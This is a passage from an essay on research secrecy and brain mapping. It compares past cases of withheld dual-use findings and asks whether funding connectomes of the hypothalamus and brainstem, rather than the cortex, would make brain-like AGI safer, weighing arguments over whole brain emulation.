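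At the end of March 2012 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reversed its advice, voting unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after some clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the majority no longer expected the papers to enable misuse in the near term and thought they could help countries monitor the virus. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could be misused directly and that its benefits would be slow to arrive. The whole board agreed that scientists urgently needed a way to share sensitive results with selected people.

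Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and Science published Fouchier's in June, so the details stayed out of the journals for five to seven months after the board's first recommendation. Nobody can show that this delay prevented an attack or an accident. But during the dispute, flu researchers paused such experiments, first for 60 days and eventually for a year, and the US government began to require reviews of risky research before funding it.

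Earlier review would have made secrecy easier. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta, and dozens of board members and advisers had joined the discussion. Epstein notes that even the 2024 American policy covers only research that the government funds.

### Weaknesses in cryptography, 2026

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

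They have good reason to expect a delay to help, because a replacement already exists. The newer "post-quantum" standards use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses, and each month of secrecy gives people more time to switch. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

It is too early to know how long the secret will last. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third group may well do the same, and Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research. By announcing that the weaknesses exist, the companies also told capable rivals that a search could succeed, but they could hardly have urged people to switch without giving a reason. The partial disclosures also caused some alarm, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026)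 describes how a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

### Does the cortex resemble a software flaw?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publication helps defenders more than attackers. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and wouldn't have obtained it anyway. It helps defenders if it leads more people to look for a fix, a good fix is possible, and people can adopt it easily.

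Disclosing a software flaw is often better than withholding it. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw without the disclosure. Security researchers therefore commonly warn the software's maker first and the public later.

Some knowledge mainly helps attackers. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems one by one. The design of a uranium centrifuge favors attackers even more, because it doesn't help anyone protect themselves from a nuclear bomb.

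Byrnes sees the cortical learning rule as closer to the centrifuge than to the software flaw. The equivalent of a patch would be a way to make brain-like AGI safe, such as a good reward function, and nobody has found one. Even if somebody did, each builder would still have to choose to use it.

Shevlane and Dafoe mostly discuss deliberate misuse, whereas Byrnes also fears that well-meaning builders will lose control of an AGI. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe extend their analysis to accidents, where the danger comes from a defect in the technology. In such cases, researchers can delay publication until they have repaired the defect. Byrnes's advice to understand the drives before the cortex follows the same logic.

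Mineault and his co-authors would weigh publishing against withholding differently, because they think the brain's algorithms may be part of what makes people safe. If they are right, publishing the brain's learning rule could help safety researchers find a way to make brain-like AGI safe. But this would probably take years, and AGI builders could start using the rule immediately.

How much detail a researcher publishes also matters. Publication makes the most difference to people who can use an idea but couldn't have discovered it. A principle mainly helps strong research groups, while working code also helps weaker ones. A neuroscientist could describe a learning rule and keep the code private, but this protects less now that AI systems can write code from a description. Partial release had limits even in 2019, when OpenAI held back its largest GPT-2 language models for fear of misuse.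 Two master's students built and released their own version to show how easy it was.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same idea. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. For example, two laboratories might find the cortical rule a month apart. Each could correctly say that, if the other is sure to publish, its own paper would bring AGI forward by a month at most, but if both held back, they might delay AGI by years.

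### Where a neuroscientist could take a finding

A neuroscientist who wanted to keep the learning rule private would have less help than the people in the earlier cases.

| Case | Who had the knowledge | Who could receive a private report | Was a fix available? | How long it stayed private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1940 | A few American laboratories | Breit's committee | No | Until about the end of the war, for some results |
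| Bird flu | Two teams and their reviewers | NSABB | Partly, through monitoring and vaccines | Five to seven months after the board's advice |
| Cryptography | At least two companies | The US government | Yes | Still private |
| Cortical learning rule | The discoverer's team and anyone who finds it independently | No body set up for the purpose | Not yet | Unknown |

In early 1939 only two groups were running the decisive neutron experiment, and they still couldn't agree to withhold their results. Thousands of scientists study the cortex. *Bridging Brains and AI*, from the BRAIN Initiative, a large brain research programme at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes a NeuroAI workshop that nearly 2,000 people attended. Most of these people will never discover the learning rule, so the unilateralist's curse won't apply to all of them. But nobody can tell which of them will discover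 it, so it is hard to organise an agreement in advance.

Scientists also have strong reasons to publish. Szilard recognised this when he suggested that the government compensate young physicists who withheld papers, perhaps with extra pay. Breit's plan to publish papers later with their original dates compensated physicists in another way, by protecting their claim to be first. A similar scheme could help a neuroscientist's students, but only if employers credited the students for work that employers couldn't read. Editors also have less control today. In 1939 nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal's office, whereas a neuroscientist can now post a paper online without asking an editor.

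No neuroscience funder, journal or institute appears to screen research for its effect on AI capabilities. The American policy that followed the bird flu dispute covered 15 pathogens and toxins, so a paper on the cortex would not have triggered a review. When neuroscientists discuss harmful uses of their work, they usually mean dangers other than faster AI progress. *A comparative review on neuroethical issues in neuroscientific and neuroethical journals* gives military use as the typical example. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics* describes an opinion from the Human Brain Project, a large European programme, on political, security, intelligence and military uses.

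The NIH could count a result that made AI more capable as a success. NINDS's *Inventing the Future of Neuroscience* describes a plan for the next decade of the BRAIN Initiative in which one of the four main areas is NeuroAI, which aims to advance both AI and neuroscience. The NIH BRAIN Initiative (2025) also calls for attention to autonomy, privacy, safety and fairness while research is under way. According to the initiative, its Neuroethics Working Group met in August 2024 to discuss AI in neuroscience research. This group is the closest there is to a suitable place to report dangerous findings privately, but its role is to bring ethics into the programme's work, not to keep such findings secret.

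Journals were poorly prepared even for biological threats. Holtcamp describes a survey in which only about 12 of 155 life-science journals had a written policy on research that could be misused. She also cites evidence that screening need not be a great burden. NIH researchers who checked 3,444 progress summaries from 2009 initially flagged just 2.9 percent.

Brain research would be harder to screen than pathogen research. Biologists can start from a list of dangerous pathogens and types of experiment, but there is no agreed list of facts about the cortex that would help an AGI builder. Publishing such a list would also show builders where to look.

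The neuroscientist could still consult trusted colleagues or a safety organisation with its own secrecy rules, but more people would then have to keep the secret. Telling an AI company would give the finding to engineers who could use it. Anthropic and OpenAI could usefully go to the government about weak cryptography because officials understood its implications and already had a replacement to recommend. An official told about the cortical learning rule would have no comparable remedy to recommend.

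## Brain mapping: which kind of knowledge does it advance?

Funders can change the order of discoveries without asking anyone to keep a secret, because they decide which research to pay for. In 2023 Byrnes concluded that better technology for mapping the brain's connections would make the arrival of AGI safer. *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, by Marblestone and Payne, uses a similar argument to ask the US Congress for $150 million to map the brains of five small mammals. Andrew Payne leads E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops mapping technology, and Byrnes says he played some role in the proposal.

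### What a connectome leaves out

To make a connectome, researchers usually cut a preserved brain into extremely thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the places where one neuron passes signals to another. This produces a list of which neurons connect to which, often with the size of each synapse as a rough guide to its strength.

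Much of what determines an animal's behaviour is missing from this list. Neurons release neuropeptides, small molecules that can drift to cells the releasing neuron doesn't touch. Whether a cell responds depends on its receptors, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that different receptors look alike under an electron microscope. A standard connectome also doesn't record which genes each cell is using or what the glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) are doing. This gap is a particular problem for Byrnes because the hypothalamus relies heavily on neuropeptides.

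A connectome can leave out much of what is needed to simulate an animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists published its connectome in 1986, but nobody has yet turned it into a faithful simulation of the worm. The most advanced attempt reproduces basic movements but can't learn.

### Why mapping might favour knowledge of the drives

Byrnes bases his argument on his division of the brain. If the cortex learns from scratch, the strengths of its connections are mostly the result of learning, like the weights of a trained neural network. A map of the cortex therefore mainly shows what one animal has learned and gives only indirect evidence of how it learned.

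Scientists have also studied the structure and cell types of the cortex in great detail. Byrnes thinks a whole-brain map is very unlikely to reveal anything about a small patch of cortex that a modest laboratory hadn't measured long ago.

The genome sets most of the wiring in the hypothalamus and brainstem, so a map would directly show the circuits Byrnes wants to understand. He estimates that these regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that researchers carefully characterise about ten more each year. At that rate, characterising 3,000 groups would take 300 years. Cheap mapping would show which groups connect to which, and help researchers choose the ones to study first.

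He concludes that cheaper mapping would add a lot to knowledge of drives and little to knowledge of learning. He doesn't expect a map to explain anything by itself, since a wiring diagram doesn't label which cells produce compassion. Researchers would still need theories and follow-up experiments. He would also like maps that include neuropeptides and their receptors, and eventually maps of human brains, because human social drives may differ from those of other animals.

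### Can a map reveal a learning rule?

The robot mice example shows why a map of learned connections is poor evidence of a learning rule. After two visits to the left door, the cheese-loving robot valued that door at 0.75. Someone who read this number from its memory would know how much the robot valued the door, but not which rule had produced the value. A learning rate of 0.5 produces 0.75 after two visits, but a learning rate of 0.75 produces it after one, and a cruder rule that adds 0.25 per visit produces it after three.

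With many such numbers, a researcher could rule out some of these. If the robot had learned the values of a hundred doors at a rate of 0.5, each value could only be 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, so a single door valued at 0.25 would exclude that rule.

Neuroscientists have applied similar reasoning to real tissue. An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, sometimes forms two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have had nearly the same activity, so they should end up the same size if activity alone determines how synapses change. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues reported that, in a tiny block of rat hippocampus, the two synapses in such pairs were almost identical in size.

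In 2022 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues used a map of part of the mouse visual cortex to look for constraints on the cortex's learning algorithms. They found that the sizes of synapses between one type of neuron fitted a mixture of two components, one that was either small or large and one that varied continuously. When two synapses joined the same pair of neurons, the small-or-large component usually matched, but the continuous one didn't. The researchers suggested that learning might set the first component and that random fluctuations might dominate the second. Such measurements can also guide models. In simulations reported in *A dynamic connectome supports the emergence of stable computational function* (2017), a network learned best when a fairly large share of the change in its synapses was independent of activity, which was similar to the share found in experiments.

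So maps of the learning subsystem reveal something about how it learns. Each of these results constrains the learning rule, but none specifies it fully enough for an engineer to implement. The results also came from small pieces of tissue, which supports Byrnes's view that mapping the rest of the cortex would add little.

The most ambitious attempt to combine wiring with activity is MICrONS, an American project that published its main results in *Nature* in April 2025. Researchers recorded neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched short videos, and then mapped the same tissue. The map covers one cubic millimetre and contains more than half a billion connections (Princeton University, 2025).

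In one of the MICrONS papers, researchers found that neurons are more likely to connect if they respond to similar features of an image, even when they lie in different visual areas. Scientists would expect this from Hebbian learning, in which neurons that are active together strengthen their connections. But the researchers also trained artificial networks to classify images, and these developed the same pattern. Engineers usually train such networks by gradient descent, so very different learning rules can evidently produce similar wiring.

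To identify the rule, researchers would want to measure the same synapses before and after an animal learned something, and to record the neurons' activity in between. Electron microscopy can't do this because it destroys the tissue, so each map shows the synapses at only one moment.

Research on fruit flies, whose whole brain has been mapped, supports the same conclusion. *When Does the Real Wiring Win* (2026) simulates a fly circuit that learns which smells to approach or avoid. The map supplied the wiring, including which dopamine cells reach which parts of the circuit. But the researchers had to add the learning rule, under which a connection weakens if its input cell is active when dopamine arrives. They tried 200 settings for properties the map doesn't record. The model learned well in 95 of these, and in 88 percent of those 95 the real wiring did better than a randomised version. However,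 brain imaging suggested that real flies have settings under which the model failed.

But a builder may be able to use a map without knowing the brain's learning rule. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) takes a neural network's layout from the fly's visual system and trains the strength of each connection to do a task. An engineer could try the same with the cortex. Byrnes's argument only partly covers this possibility. He thinks builders can already copy much of the cortex's wiring plan from published papers, but a complete map would contain details they lack.

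Maps of the steering subsystem could also reveal something about learning. The locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem, sends fibres through much of the brain and affects attention and learning. According to the Allen Institute's *out of the blue*, scientists who traced its neurons gained "new insight into how the brain learns". A funder of brainstem maps will probably get some information about learning as well as about drives.

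### Keeping emulation possible

Byrnes also favours mapping because it might make whole brain emulation possible at about the same time as brain-like AGI. He would prefer emulation because its builders would have a better idea of what they were getting. If the person emulated is kind and reasonably clever, the emulation should be too. It also wouldn't have to learn everything from scratch, and he considers such learning a major source of safety problems. Many emulations could then work on alignment at high speed, or governments could allow emulations and ban other kinds of AGI.

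He had long thought this unrealistic, because anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate a person would also know enough to build a brain-like AGI, and somebody would probably do that first. But if a complete human connectome already existed, the discovery that made brain-like AGI possible might soon make emulation possible too. With very good secrecy and some luck, there might be a few years in which only emulations existed.

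This hope also depends on understanding the drives. If researchers understood the cortex but got the hypothalamus wrong, the emulation might be as intelligent as the original person and lack whatever made that person safe. Byrnes adds that a computer might need to store memories in a different form from the brain, and that converting them could take years.

The main danger, which Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014), is that work towards emulation might first produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing any particular person. He thought such AI might be less safe than AI designed in other ways. Even if emulation did come first, people would still face superhuman AI later.

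The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but argues that a project that solved anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the problems would do harm. Somewhere in that range, the project would have a partial emulation that did something powerful but wasn't a person. If it had emulated a mouse's cortex, for example, an AI developer could copy the design, enlarge it and train it for other purposes.

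The essay predicts that projects will make this worse by using machine learning to fill gaps in their data. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which sets out a plan for the field, says that recordings of individual cells throughout a human brain will probably never be available. It proposes studying small animals to learn how a cell's structure determines its function, then applying the results to larger brains. If developers instead train the missing parts until the system works, they may get something that behaves like a human for 30 seconds and then becomes steadily stranger, because it doesn't learn as humans do.

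Supporters of emulation have several replies. One, writing in the discussion of the essay, would start with flies and mice, where researchers can check an emulation against the animal. This supporter also doubts that a scan would reveal the brain's algorithms, since researchers can read every number inside an LLM and still don't have a theory of intelligence. Another reply is that AI companies are advancing so quickly that a leak from an emulation project might make little difference. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that the research could be useful long before any emulation exists, for example through better brain-computer interfaces. In *Whole brain emulation*, 80,000 Hours recommends research on how to govern emulations but is unsure whether speeding up their development would be good.

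The essay has a good answer to the point about AI companies. There would be little reason to build an emulation unless it could do something important that the companies' systems can't. If it could, some earlier version probably gave a computer part of that ability, and others could have copied it.

This argument is much stronger against building emulations than against making maps. Byrnes agrees with it about projects that aim at a complete emulation, and the writer leans slightly toward believing that mapping alone could be helpful. In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes argues that people shouldn't worry much about emulation without understanding. He says even the fastest modern computer can't simulate the individual transistors of the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time, so a practical emulation would have to reproduce the brain's algorithm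 and leave out most of the physical detail.

The comparison doesn't settle how much detail an emulation needs. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a simplified but still biologically realistic emulation could run in real time on 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips. Large AI companies have more chips than that, but they lack a brain map to load and the rules by which synapses change over hours and days.

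Byrnes and the essay's writer also disagree about whether safe research can be useful. The writer suspects that work on drives is safe partly because it avoids the core of how intelligence works, and that it will fail to solve alignment for the same reason. The writer adds that researchers have often accepted a little extra AI progress in exchange for safety, with bad results, and that funders couldn't tell in advance which projects would do harm. Byrnes accepts that even his ideal mapping project might bring AGI slightly closer. He thinks funders should give that risk very great but not infinite weight, and should judge each argument on its merits.

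*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* attempts to put a number on the risk. It guesses that neuroscience accounts for about 3 percent of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7 percent of a year's worldwide spending on relevant neuroscience. The expected acceleration from spending that sum on emulation research is then

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

A more worrying version assumes that each decade brings a 20 percent chance of a neuroscience breakthrough worth five years of AI progress. That averages one year per decade, so the 3 percent becomes 10 percent and the estimate rises to about 2.6 days. On the same assumptions, the $150 million proposal would bring AGI forward by about one to four days. These averages would be far too low for a project likely to find the cortex's learning rule and too high for one that studied only the hypothalamus.

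### Brain mapping in 2026

The largest complete brain maps are still of fruit flies, and the largest mammalian map with matching recordings covers about 0.2 percent of a mouse's brain.

| Map | Size | Part of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| FlyWire, 2024 | 139,255 neurons | Whole brain of a female fruit fly |
| Male fruit fly, 2026 | More than 166,000 neurons | Whole brain and nerve cord |
| MICrONS, 2025 | More than half a billion connections | One cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex |
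| E11 Bio pilot, 2025 | A small block of tissue | Mouse hippocampus |

*See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented the newest of these maps in September, which Google, the Janelia research campus and others made together. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) reports that developers soon connected the map to the video game *Doom*.

Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate human brains, used the 2024 map to simulate a fly. The simulated fly, shown in March 2026, walks, turns and grooms its antennae. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model has no rules for changing its synapses, so the fly can't form a memory. If the report is accurate, the demonstration fits Byrnes's argument, because the map was enough to reproduce some innate behaviour but gave the company no way to make the fly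 learn. Byrnes supports Eon's plan to map a human brain, but he is pessimistic about its plan to simulate one without first understanding the algorithms.

Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. Marblestone and Payne say that doing so with conventional methods would cost billions of dollars and take about a decade. Much of the expense comes from correcting mistakes made by software. In a map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron they checked. At that rate, checking the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take about 245 million hours, or more than 120,000 years of full-time work.

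E11 Bio is trying to remove most of this labour. Its method, PRISM, makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which acts as a barcode. If the software loses track of a fibre, it can find the matching barcode further along. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this made tracing more accurate and added molecular detail. PRISM also uses light microscopes, which are cheaper than electron microscopes. Marblestone and Payne expect such advances to reduce the cost of a mouse connectome to about $30 million. Both lead organisations that promote the technology, and nobody has yet produced a mouse connectome at that price.

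Cheaper mapping won't help explain the drives if scientists use it on the cortex. The big mammalian projects have so far concentrated on the cortex and hippocampus, both in Byrnes's learning subsystem. A Harvard centre that received $3.3 million in fiscal 2024, according to NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS*, also chose to start with the hippocampus and nearby areas. Marblestone and Payne complain that existing maps of pieces of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward and social behaviour.

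Other scientists may soon have more choice about what to map. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images for FlyWire, plans to make smaller maps on request for researchers who lack the equipment. Someone who studies parental care could ask for maps of the same part of the hypothalamus in two species.

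Much more money may follow. In July 2026 a White House report recommended "moonshot infrastructure" for mapping mammalian brains. The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics* quotes the report's argument that circuit diagrams could help explain depression, addiction and autism. Some neuroscientists fear that the programme would take money from basic research, which has already had large cuts.

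AI will probably make brain maps more informative too. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to help scientists build predictive models of neural circuits from wiring data. This could speed up work on the hypothalamus, but it might also let someone find out more about learning from a map of the cortex than any human has managed.

### What a funder would pay for

A funder who accepted Byrnes's argument would start with the hypothalamus and brainstem, and choose animals with different social lives. Marblestone and Payne do choose their animals this way, and would map a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a territorial tree shrew and a naked mole-rat, which lives in colonies with a single breeding queen. If voles and mice differ in a circuit that responds to companions, that circuit might help explain why voles form pairs.

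A map of one vole's brain would not show whether an unusual connection was innate or the result of that animal's experiences. Wiring that recurs in several voles is more likely to be innate. A funder might therefore prefer mapping the deep regions of several voles to mapping the whole brain of one, although a partial map would cut off the long fibres that connect these regions to the rest of the brain.

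The funder would also pay for labels that show neuropeptides and receptors, and for the experiments and theory needed to interpret the maps. It would not pay to record how synapses in the cortex change as an animal learns, or to develop simulations that learn as the brain does. Those projects would supply the knowledge that a static map leaves out.

The $150 million proposal would need some changes. It would openly publish maps of whole brains, including the cortex, and provide a viewer that any AI laboratory could use. It also lists training in brain-inspired AI engineering and designs for energy-efficient chips as benefits, which Byrnes would presumably consider drawbacks. If he is right about the cortex, publishing a map of it would do little harm, but a more cautious funder could release maps of the deep regions first and withhold the cortex map until outside reviewers had judged what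 it might reveal.

Byrnes's two reasons for mapping lead to different budgets. A funder interested only in drives could leave out most of the cortex, but one who wanted to keep emulation possible would have to map the whole human cortex. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning a human brain would cost about $4 billion, even with faster microscopes than mapping projects now use. In 2023 Byrnes thought it reasonable to hope for a complete human connectome in the 2030s. He now talks about a basic one in 2040, or in 2050 or later if money is short. He expects brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, so it could easily arrive before the connectome. A funder with a limited budget would therefore do better to spend it on mapping the drives of small mammals.
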